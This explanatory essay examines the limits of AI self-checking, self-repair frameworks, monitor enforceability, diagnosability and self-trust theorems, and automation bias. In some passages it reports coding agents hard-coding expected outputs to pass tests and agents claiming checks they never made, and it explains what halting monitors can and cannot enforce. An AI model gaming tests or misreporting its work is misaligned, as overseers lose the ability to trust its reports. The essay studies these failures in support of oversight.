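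The difference seems to come largely from training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of mind, while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these reasoning-model examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the average blind spot by 89%.

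These improvements are impressive, but every question in the benchmark contained an error, so the results don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer (H in Zhang's formula).

The main results also depend on errors that Tsui inserted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to catch, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They missed the rest whether the errors were presented as their own or someone else's, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them. The blind spot may therefore explain only a small part of why models miss the errors they make naturally.

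Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient when they judge work they have already finished, and reasoning hasn't removed this leniency. In one of their settings, a monitor was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the conversation implied that it had written the code itself. This leniency is compatible with Tsui's results, because recovering from a slip midway through a solution is a different task from grading the finished solution.

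Starting a fresh conversation removes much of that leniency, but it doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models', even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A model may repeat the misreading that led to its answer, or it may be more likely to accept answers written in its own style.

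### What outside evidence changes

A model gains little new evidence by rereading its answer. In the invoice example, the new evidence comes from the payment ledger.

Outside evidence also protects right answers. If a program replaces an answer only when the answer fails a reliable test, it never replaces a right one, so H is zero and revision can't reduce accuracy. In the earlier example, the model that started at 95% would gain 2 points instead of losing 2.75.

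How much protection this gives depends on the evidence. A software test checks a program's behaviour only on particular inputs. A tool such as a search engine can supply a missing fact, but the fact may be out of date. A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee because it verifies every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

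Even with good tests, repairing an answer may be a poor use of computing power. In 2023, Theo Olausson and colleagues studied models that wrote a program, received the failed test results, explained the error and tried again. The gains from repair shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when the researchers compared it with using the same amount of computing power to write more programs from scratch. Repair worked better when a stronger model or a person explained the error, which suggests that the models were limited by their ability to diagnose errors.

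Whether a repair is worthwhile depends partly on the number of model calls it takes. Suppose, for example, that each fresh attempt at a task has a 30% chance of success, and that a repair takes two calls, one to explain the error and one to fix it. The model could use the same two calls to make two fresh attempts, with a 51% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.7²) if the attempts are independent. A repair that works less than 51% of the time is therefore a worse choice, provided that the tests can identify a success.

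### When the tests are incomplete

Incomplete tests let some wrong answers through, and each retry gives another chance for this to happen. Suppose a coding agent is right on 60% of its attempts, and the tests catch 80% of its wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 60% chance of being right and an 8% chance of being wrong but passing. If the agent keeps trying until the tests pass, 88% of the programs it delivers will be right (60/68).

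On a harder task, only 10% of attempts are right and 18% are wrong but pass the same tests, so 36% of the delivered programs will be right (10/28). Making more attempts produces more programs that pass, but doesn't raise the share that are right. An agent that has learned to optimize for passing the tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs, will do even worse.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) provides a real example of how much tests can miss. Coding agents wrote programs for a simulated missile-defence decision, and 48 of the programs passed all of 200 random tests. On a further million random cases, those 48 programs failed an average of 387 times each. A program with that failure rate has a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests, and a 95% chance of seeing it fail would require about 7,700 tests.

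A second check can't catch a mistake it shares with the first. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes software for a satellite catalogue in which two supposedly independent checks used the same table of status codes. If the table gave the wrong meaning for a code, both checks made the same mistake, so comparing their results could not reveal it. The errors were found only on a second pass that went back to the original catalogue's own definitions. An agent that writes both a program and its tests can likewise build the same misunderstanding into both.

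### Is a second model better than the same one?

A second model is useful as a check on the first to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. With three wrong options, models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The 71 models on one leaderboard agreed 60% of the time. A monitor that raises an alarm only when two such models disagree would therefore miss 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

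Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Pairing the two best models is therefore less likely to solve the problem. This agreement also distorts grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, mistakes the two shared counted as correct. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

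Later studies found that different models make similar mistakes in other subjects too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98%, but voting could not identify which one.

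Voting did much better in Ron and colleagues' experiment with 48 programs. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures at all. This happened even though two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 test cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

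These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ron and colleagues compared voting with an average program, while the legal study compared it with the best model. Beating the average is still valuable when a designer can't tell which program or model is best. But if one is known to be much better than the others, adding weaker voters can make the result worse.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6's reviews of its own work with reviews by other models. The test used 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh conversations found 43% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash,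 a smaller model, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

The records behind this comparison are weak. Song's own audit found no raw output to check for the same-model reviews. It also excluded one run because most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them.

Who made the error also matters. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and one another's solutions to difficult maths problems. All three found the errors of Claude, the weakest model, easiest to spot. GPT-5 had more trouble with Gemini's errors than with its own. Claude marked nearly every solution as correct, whichever model had written it. A weaker outside reviewer may therefore be less useful than a strong model reviewing itself.

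A second model can also help because it has no particular bias towards the first model's output. Models often favour their own output, and Khullar and colleagues cite evidence that they do so partly because the text is familiar to them. This preference can be harmless if the model's output is better. But W.-L. Chen and colleagues (2025), whom they also cite, found that it distorts a model's judgement disproportionately often when the model's own output is wrong.

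### Frameworks that offer self-healing

Several projects have built self-correction into the software around an agent. *VIGIL* (December 2025) supervises an agent by reading its logs. *SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) describes a system that repairs agents' source code. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes new rules for itself, which are tested before they are kept.

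| System | What fixed code does | What a model does | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | Scores events, finds problems and picks a strategy | Drafts the changes | Part of the agent's instructions, plus proposed code |
| SelfHeal | Runs the tools and limits the process to three rounds | Diagnoses, repairs and reviews | One file of an agent's code |
| Self-Healing Harness | Decides when to step in and which rules to keep | Scores the agent's work and writes the rules | The agent's stored rules |

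Only the harness clearly carries out self-repair, because the agent that failed also writes the correction. The other two mainly repair a different program.

VIGIL uses fixed rules to turn each event in the log into an "emotion" with a strength between 0 and 1. For example, a late reminder might count as frustration at 0.9, which then halves every 12 hours. Frustration or anxiety of at least 0.4 marks a problem to repair. These emotions are just severity scores, but they let people trace why the system acted.

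The test used one artificial reminder agent and 12 events. Before the repair, the agent reported success for all 12 reminders without waiting for the underlying system to confirm it. After the repair, it never did this, and the average delay fell from 97 seconds to 8. Some of that drop may come from better measurement, because the old logs mixed two time standards, which made the calculated delays unreliable. The test did not compare the repair method with another or include cases where the agent was healthy.

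VIGIL's own diagnostic tool also crashed during the test. The system identified the conflicting setting and suggested two fixes, and a person then made the change by hand. The paper later calls this self-repair without outside intervention, which overstates what happened. A person also has to start each review, so VIGIL isn't yet a closed loop.

In SelfHeal, one model proposes a repair, and a second copy of the same model reviews it. Both can search the web, and the first can consult 23 repair rules that another model summarised from past bugs. Islam and colleagues tested the system on 37 bugs that made agents produce wrong output without crashing. They counted a repair as successful if the corrected code passed a test file.

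| Version, using Gemini 3 Pro | Bugs repaired, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 22 |
| Without the reviewer | 19 |
| Without web search | 17 |
| Without the repair rules | 15 |
| A single prompt with no tools | 13 |

The rules and web search seem to help more than the reviewer, although differences of a few bugs could easily be due to chance. The full system identified the right part of the agent in 34 cases and the right line in 27, so it often found roughly where the fault was without repairing it.

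SelfHeal never runs the code it repairs, so it lacks the most useful outside evidence. However, the reviewer can read the test file later used to judge the repair, and it sends comments to the model making the repair. A company with an unfamiliar bug would usually have no such file. Every program in the evaluation also had a known bug, so the results don't show whether SelfHeal would leave working code unchanged.

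The Self-Healing Harness detects when an agent's scores stall or drop, then prompts the agent to write a rule that would prevent the problem. To test the rule, fixed code replays up to three sessions that went wrong and up to two that went well on some measure. It keeps the rule if at least one failure improves by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and nothing else gets worse by that much.

The harness rejected 383 rules based on the replays. Of these, 211 had helped with the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. A system that checked only whether the original problem had gone away would have kept all 211, so testing for side effects looks very worthwhile.

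The true number of harmful rules could be higher, because two protected sessions can't reveal every side effect. It could also be lower, because the harness compares each replay with the original session, and an agent's results vary from run to run. A session chosen because it went well will often go worse the second time, even if the new rule does nothing. Replaying the same sessions without the rule would have shown how often this happened.

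When the harness can't replay a session, it uses a much weaker test. It checks the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure becomes less frequent. If it has no earlier record, it assumes that the failure used to happen every time, so one session without the failure is enough for the rule to pass. A useless rule against a failure that happens half the time would therefore pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the harness never rejected a rule.

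Agents with the harness scored higher than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the gains were clearly larger than chance. In the largest comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra's average score on office-style tasks rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues did not try a version that kept every rule, so they can't say how much of the benefit came from the testing. The harness also raised total costs by 72% and made the work take 1.7 to 7 times as long.

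Good rules can also do harm in combination. On the same office-style tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness started slightly ahead of the ordinary agent and ended slightly behind it, as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agent may have had too many to consult. The harness has a safeguard that retests all the rules together, but it only replays saved sessions and checks for a clear drop in one of them, so it could not detect a slight decline spread over many new tasks.

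## Which limits on self-checking and self-repair can be proved?

Several limits on self-checking and self-repair have been proved mathematically. If half or more of a group of components may be faulty, their tests of one another can't reliably identify the faulty ones. A monitor that can only halt an agent can't make it finish its work. No program can correctly check every other program, and no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Each proof depends on assumptions, so a designer can sometimes avoid the limit by changing one of them.

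### Two units that accuse each other

Suppose a company runs two checking programs, A and B, which test each other, and each reports that the other is faulty. If only A is faulty, its report is false and B's is true. But the reports also fit the case where only B is faulty, so the company can detect that there is a fault but cannot isolate it to one program.

Preparata, Metze and Chien extended this to any number of units in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966; journal version 1967). In their model, each test gives a verdict of healthy or faulty. A healthy tester is always right, but a faulty one may give either verdict on any unit. They proved that if up to t units may be faulty, identifying them from the verdicts requires at least 2t + 1 units.

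To see why 2t units are too few, split them into two halves of t units. Suppose every unit reports that its own half is healthy and the other half is faulty. Healthy units report correctly and faulty units can report anything, so either half could be the faulty one. No unit is faulty in both cases, so a repairer can't identify even one unit that certainly needs replacing.

If 2t + 1 units all test one another and at most t are faulty, at least t + 1 are healthy and report one another healthy. Any group of t + 1 units that all report one another healthy must be healthy. If one were faulty, the others would be faulty too for having reported it healthy, which would make t + 1 faults. The group's test results then identify every faulty unit.

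### Five units and two faults

For two faults, the theorem requires five units. Ten tests are enough if the units form a circle and each tests the next two. Suppose units 1 and 2 are faulty and give these verdicts:

| Tester | Verdict on the next unit | Verdict on the one after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | 2 is healthy | 3 is faulty |
| 2 (faulty) | 3 is faulty | 4 is faulty |
| 3 | 4 is healthy | 5 is healthy |
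| 4 | 5 is healthy | 1 is faulty |
| 5 | 1 is faulty | 2 is faulty |

The diagnoser has to use the limit of two faults to identify the faulty units. Units 3 and 4 both reported unit 5 healthy, so if unit 5 were faulty, they would be faulty too, making three faults. Unit 5 is therefore healthy, and its reports that units 1 and 2 are faulty are correct. Counting the fault reports against each unit would give the wrong answer, because unit 3 is healthy but has two against it, while unit 2 is faulty and has only one.

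If the faulty units are not neighbours, say 1 and 3, the healthy ones form a loop in which 2 reports 4 healthy, 4 reports 5 healthy and 5 reports 2 healthy. A fault in any of them would imply a fault in all three, so all three are healthy. Unit 5 then identifies unit 1, and unit 2 identifies unit 3. Every pair of faults in a circle of five fits one of these two patterns.

If each unit tests only the next one, faults in units 1 and 2 can produce the same test results as a fault in unit 1 alone, because only unit 1 tests unit 2. Preparata and colleagues proved that to identify up to t faulty units, each unit needs at least t testers. With fewer, a unit and all its testers could be faulty without exceeding t faults.

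The simpler circle is still useful for repair because unit 1 is faulty under both explanations, so a repairer can replace it and test again. With at most two faults, the circle of five always identifies at least one of them. This approach takes half as many tests per round but may take more rounds. Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal (1994), in *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems*, studied another compromise. When up to t units are faulty, the diagnoser narrows them down to a set of at most t + 1 suspects, so the repairer may replace a healthy unit.

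The theorem covers only what a diagnoser can work out from the units' verdicts on one another. An outside test can still show which units are faulty, as when the company compares A's and B's answers with the bank's ledger. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the majority is right. If three of the five units are faulty and report one another healthy, a diagnoser using the same reasoning will judge those three healthy and the other two faulty. This is a serious problem for self-repair by copies of a model, because a fault in the model's weights is present in every copy.

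The assumption that healthy testers are always right is also unrealistic for language models, which can overlook mistakes without having any particular fault. *Hybrid Fault diagnosis capability analysis of Hypercubes under the PMC model* (2017) lists both this assumption and the assumption that faults are permanent. According to *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022), some later work allows healthy units to make mistakes and compares the results of several testers.

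### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

Voting can reduce occasional mistakes. Von Neumann calculated by how much in his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

Suppose three components answer the same yes-or-no question. Each is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two components are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is

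3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.1, the probability that the majority is wrong is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Voting helps only if p is below one half. If each component is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

A shared cause of error can remove the gain. Suppose some invoices are so badly scanned that all three components misread them, while their other mistakes remain independent. Each component is still wrong 10% of the time:

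| Share of each component's errors from the shared cause | Error rate of the majority |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| One tenth | 3.3% |
| Half | 5.8% |
| All | 10% |

Adding more components doesn't remove the errors they share. If each component is wrong 10% of the time, and half of those errors come from bad scans that mislead every component, the majority will be wrong at least 5% of the time however many components vote.

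Majority voting can even be less reliable than a single component. Suppose three components vote, their errors always come in pairs, and each of the three pairs is wrong together 5% of the time. Each component belongs to two pairs, so it is wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 15% of the time. Von Neumann explicitly assumed that errors were independent. Without that assumption, he could guarantee only that the majority's error rate was no higher than the sum of the components' rates. Since language models often make the same mistakes, his formula for independent errors will usually overstate the benefit of polling several of them.

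The part that counts the votes can fail too. If it reports the wrong result with probability ε, independently of the other errors, the overall error rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

When three components each err independently 10% of the time and a voter takes the majority answer, the overall error rate depends on how often the voter itself errs. A voter that errs 1% of the time gives an overall rate of 3.7%, while one that errs 10% of the time gives 12.2%, which is worse than using one component alone. Even with perfect components, the overall rate can't fall below the voter's own error rate, because the voter produces the final output.

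Von Neumann also considered long chains of components that vote at every stage. If the probability ε that a component fails is below one sixth, the error rate can settle at a stable level, only slightly above ε when ε is small. If ε is one sixth or more, the output gradually becomes no better than a coin toss. His general method for building such networks roughly tripled the number of components with each extra stage, which he considered impractical.

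Von Neumann found a way around this floor on the error rate, which he called multiplexing. It represents each yes or no by a large bundle of lines, so a small proportion of wrong lines doesn't change the meaning. The system repeatedly shuffles the lines and takes majority votes in groups of three. If the voters were perfect and 20% of the lines were wrong, one round would reduce this to about 10%, a second to 3% and a third to 0.3%. With imperfect voters, a large enough bundle can still make the chance of misreading it as small as desired, provided that the voters are reliable enough and their errors are independent. But if a single program has to turn the bundle into a decision about whether to pay, that program's error rate sets a new floor.

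Repeated correction matters for stored information too. In one of von Neumann's examples, a memory unit has a fixed chance of error in each cycle. If that chance is 1%, the stored answer has a 43% chance of being wrong after 100 cycles. Gács (1986) continued this line of work and concluded that a computer built from unreliable parts must actively maintain whatever it stores.

Von Neumann proved that a reliable system doesn't need perfectly reliable parts, which is encouraging for oversight. But his proof covers random errors in carrying out a correct design, not a mistake in the design that every component shares.

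### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Even a monitor that never makes a mistake is limited by the actions it can take. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule against something bad happening, where any violation occurs at a definite point in a run and nothing the program does later can put it right.

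The proof follows from what such a monitor can observe and do. It observes only the current run, so whether a run satisfies the rule must depend on that run alone. It also can't observe future steps. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to halt the program, because the program might stop before correcting the violation. The monitor must also reject any bad run after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

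"Never pay the same invoice twice" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by halting the agent just before the second payment. "Pay every valid invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent could always pay an outstanding invoice later. Halting the agent would only ensure that it never does. In Schneider's example, a seller takes a customer's money. A halting monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

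A monitor that observes only one run cannot enforce rules that compare different possible runs. Suppose the agent's emails to one supplier must not depend on another supplier's confidential prices. Checking this requires knowing what the agent would have written if the prices had been different. Schneider calls such rules information flow policies.

Monitors can't enforce even some safety properties. A rule that nobody may wait more than an hour for a resource is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the program is halted. A monitor can enforce a limit of 1,000 program steps, because halting the program also stops the count.

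To enforce a safety property, a monitor must see every relevant action before it takes effect, be able to stop the program, and be isolated so that the program can't change it. OpenAI's monitor for API customers doesn't meet the first condition, because it works asynchronously. The rule also has to cover every route to the forbidden result. For example, a rule forbidding a payment must cover an agent paying through the bank's interface, by card, or by emailing a clerk.

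Other methods can go beyond safety properties. Engineers can analyse a program before running it, and if they prove that it obeys a rule, it needs no monitor for that rule. In proof-carrying code, which Schneider describes, a program comes with a proof that its user can check mechanically. A designer can also enforce a stricter rule than the one intended. Banning all emails would keep the prices confidential but would also prevent the agent from answering suppliers.

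### Holding back and inserting actions

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change what the agent does. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, modelled monitors that can suppress a program's actions, insert new ones, or do both. They required every resulting run to obey the rule, and any run that already obeyed it to keep its meaning.

How much this helps depends on whether actions can wait. Suppose every payment must have a matching ledger entry, and the agent pays first and writes the entry afterwards. If the monitor must pass on each action immediately, allowing the payment risks leaving it without an entry, and changing it may spoil a run that the entry would have made acceptable. Ligatti and colleagues proved that when a program can attempt any sequence of actions, a monitor under this restriction can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert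 actions.

If the payment can wait, the monitor can hold it, let the agent continue as though it had gone through, and release it with the ledger entry. A monitor that holds back actions until the whole sequence is acceptable can enforce any rule that a program can check on a single finished run, as long as the rule allows doing nothing. In the paper's example, a customer at a market takes apples and pays for them, and the monitor releases neither action until the customer has done both.

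This result assumes that every run ends. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) extended the theory to programs that may run forever. It proved that a monitor can enforce "infinite renewal properties", rules under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps reaching points where stopping would also be acceptable. These include all safety properties, as well as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit.

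Overlapping obligations don't qualify. Suppose each new invoice arrives before the agent pays the previous one. The agent may eventually pay every invoice, but at least one is always outstanding. A monitor that waited until none was outstanding would hold the payments forever.

Ligatti and colleagues also acknowledge that a monitor can't delay some actions. It can't simulate sending an email if the agent needs a real reply before it can continue. If the ledger entry must include a reference number from the bank, the payment has to go out first. Inserting an action may also require passwords or secret keys that the monitor lacks. If the designer gives the monitor the bank credentials to make missing payments, the monitor has to determine which payments are right, and it can make the same mistakes as the agent.

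### Rice's theorem

A program that could determine in advance, from any agent's code, whether the agent would ever break a rule would make much of this monitoring unnecessary. A result that Rice proved in 1953, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, rules out such a program. East Carolina University's *Rice's Theorem* gives a modern version. Two programs are equivalent if they produce the same results on every input, including running forever on the same inputs. If equivalent programs always share a property, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

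The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could use it to write a second program that stops exactly when the first predicts that the second won't, so the prediction would be wrong.

No checker can always determine whether a program would ever pay an invoice twice, because such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To test whether some program X stops, we could write a new program that runs X with its output, including any payments, switched off and then pays an invoice twice. The new program makes the double payment exactly when X stops, so checking for the double payment would determine whether X stops. Similar constructions work for the other properties that the theorem covers.

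The theorem also limits repair, because a repairer that could always tell whether a patched program was free of double payments would be the checker that the theorem rules out.

But the theorem rules out only a method that answers correctly for every program. An engineer can still prove that a particular program never pays twice. A checker can approve only the programs it can verify and reject the rest, including some that are correct. Wikipedia's *Rice's theorem* lists other ways around the limit, such as having programmers supply proofs with their code, or using methods that catch many bugs but not necessarily all.

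Rice's theorem applies to questions about what a program computes, not to questions about its structure. One structural question, from Harvey Mudd College teaching material, is whether a simple model of a computer has more than 500 reachable control states. The theorem doesn't apply here because the answer can differ between two programs that compute the same thing. A designer can also restrict the language so that programs always finish, or limit programs to a fixed number of possible states, which a checker can in principle search completely.

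Checking a single action is easier still. A monitor can decide whether the next payment would be a duplicate by searching a finite ledger, without predicting everything the agent might do.

Real computers have limited memory, so in theory a checker could follow all their possible states, but there are usually far too many for this to be practical. A language model that writes a limited amount of text always stops. It is hard to check mainly because it is large and lacks a complete specification, and Rice's theorem has little to do with either problem.

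### Gödel, Löb and self-trust

A repairer could require a proof before making any change. Could it also prove that its own method of proof is sound?

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can recognise its axioms (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). The theorem doesn't apply to some useful systems, including a standard theory of Euclidean geometry, because they express too little about whole numbers.

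For the proof, let F be such a system. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F can't prove G. If F is consistent, it can't prove G. F can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent.

Even if F could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

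Löb's theorem extends this limit from consistency to trust in particular conclusions. Suppose F can prove "if F proves A, then A is true". Löb showed that F can then prove A. In symbols, with □A meaning that F proves A,

□(□A → A) → □A

The theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose F proves "if F proves A, then A is true" but doesn't prove A. Then adding the axiom "A is false" to F creates no contradiction. The larger system can still prove the quoted sentence, and combining it with the new axiom shows that F doesn't prove A. But that is equivalent to the larger system being consistent, so the larger system proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem a consistent system can't do. F must therefore prove A.

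By Löb's theorem, a proof system can't trust itself about a statement "except when it already knows the answer", as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it. Limiting the system to short proofs doesn't automatically avoid the problem, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Replacing proof with knowledge doesn't automatically avoid it either, since the theorem also holds for logics of knowledge that meet certain conditions, according to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024).

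Suppose a repairer may install a patch only after proving it safe, and another repairer that uses the same formal system reports that it has such a proof. The first repairer can't adopt a general rule that whatever the other has proved is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a similar case and a simple solution, obtaining the proof and checking it line by line. This is slower than trusting the report, but the theorem doesn't prevent it.

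Replacing itself is a harder problem for a repairer, which might try to prove in advance that every future conclusion of its successor will be true. Löb's theorem blocks such a proof if both use the same axioms, which LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls the Löbian obstacle. The repairer could instead prove a narrower claim, such as that the successor can't send a payment without first checking the ledger. It could also leave the proof checker unchanged and allow the successor to rewrite only other parts.

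ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics, illustrates the difference between checking individual cases and giving a general guarantee. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* points out that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. Any single proof uses only finitely many axioms, so ZFC can prove the consistency of the axioms behind each proof separately. But if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove the consistency of all its axioms together. The same paper suggests that a system that estimates probabilities might be able to trust itself in a way that a proof system can't, but presents this as plausible, not as a theorem.

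Löb's theorem doesn't constrain a repairer that relies on tests, but such a repairer has no proof that its changes are safe. Some coding agents rewrite their own code and favour changes that raise their benchmark scores. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement, so the highest-scoring version may be a poor one to build on.

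### Do people escape these limits?

Some philosophers have argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds are not machines, because a person can see that G is true while the formal system can't prove it. But the person has shown only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person needs a separate reason to believe the system is consistent. For a complicated system, the person may not have one, or may be wrong about its consistency.

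*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) classifies several misunderstandings behind arguments that use Gödel's theorem to show that the mind is not a machine. It also discusses Gödel's own, more careful conclusion that either the human mind can do more mathematics than any machine, or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. Gödel's theorem doesn't establish which is true.

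People can sometimes justify confidence in a formal system by using assumptions from outside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is possible for many theories. A machine with those extra assumptions can make the same argument. Rice's theorem doesn't show that human reviewers have an advantage either, since it doesn't show that a person can correctly judge every program.

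## When is an automated repairer trusted beyond its competence?

People trust an automated repairer beyond its competence when they let it make changes without approval to fix kinds of faults it hasn't been tested on. Competence here means measured success on a stated class of faults, such as correcting 95% of the double payments that retries cause.

A program that is right only 60% of the time may be safe to use if it can only make suggestions. But one that is right 99% of the time about retries has too much authority if it can also rewrite the list of suppliers, because no test supports letting it do that. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, also had too much authority, because one faulty sensor was enough to make it move the plane's tail.

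### How the gap opens

Operators see every alert but rarely check a diagnosis, so they can easily mistake a good detection record for diagnostic skill. With standard logs, Zhu and Pu's models detected nearly every failure but almost never found its origin. A team that judged such a model by its alerts would see good reason to trust it with repairs.

People also mistake fluent explanations for evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. In one session, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

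Some agents report checks they never made. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions, used a language model to look for agents that overstated how complete or well tested their work was. It found severe cases in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page the link was on. The rate depends on the model's definition of severe. At 1.8%, a team running 200 sessions a week would get three or four severe cases a week.

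A dashboard with no alerts is weak evidence of recovery, because automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is too late to contain. For example, a filter that blocks duplicate payments keeps the ledger correct even if the invoice agent sends more duplicates every week. When the filter finally misses some, the problem seems sudden. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, which here would mean counting blocked payments as well as completed ones.

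### The operators who are left

Bainbridge was a psychologist writing about chemical plants and aircraft, but her argument applies well to AI. Designers automate the work they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rare and difficult cases, which the operator now gets less practice at handling. An operator who controlled a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for its state, but one who responds to an alarm has to act without that knowledge.

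Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm helps, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators rarely have to step in.

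*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments that followed. It distinguishes complacency, where people don't monitor automation closely enough, from automation bias, where they accept its output without enough checking. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both affect experts as well as beginners.

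In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and 82% when it varied. In another experiment, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people had a computer aid that was usually right. When it failed to mention a problem, they responded to the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without the aid. When it gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, although other instruments contradicted it.

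### Reviewing AI diagnoses

Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence of automation bias with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

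| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working product, so the percentages may not apply in hospitals. The opening run of correct answers is realistic, though, because a repairer that starts with easy faults will build trust in the same way.

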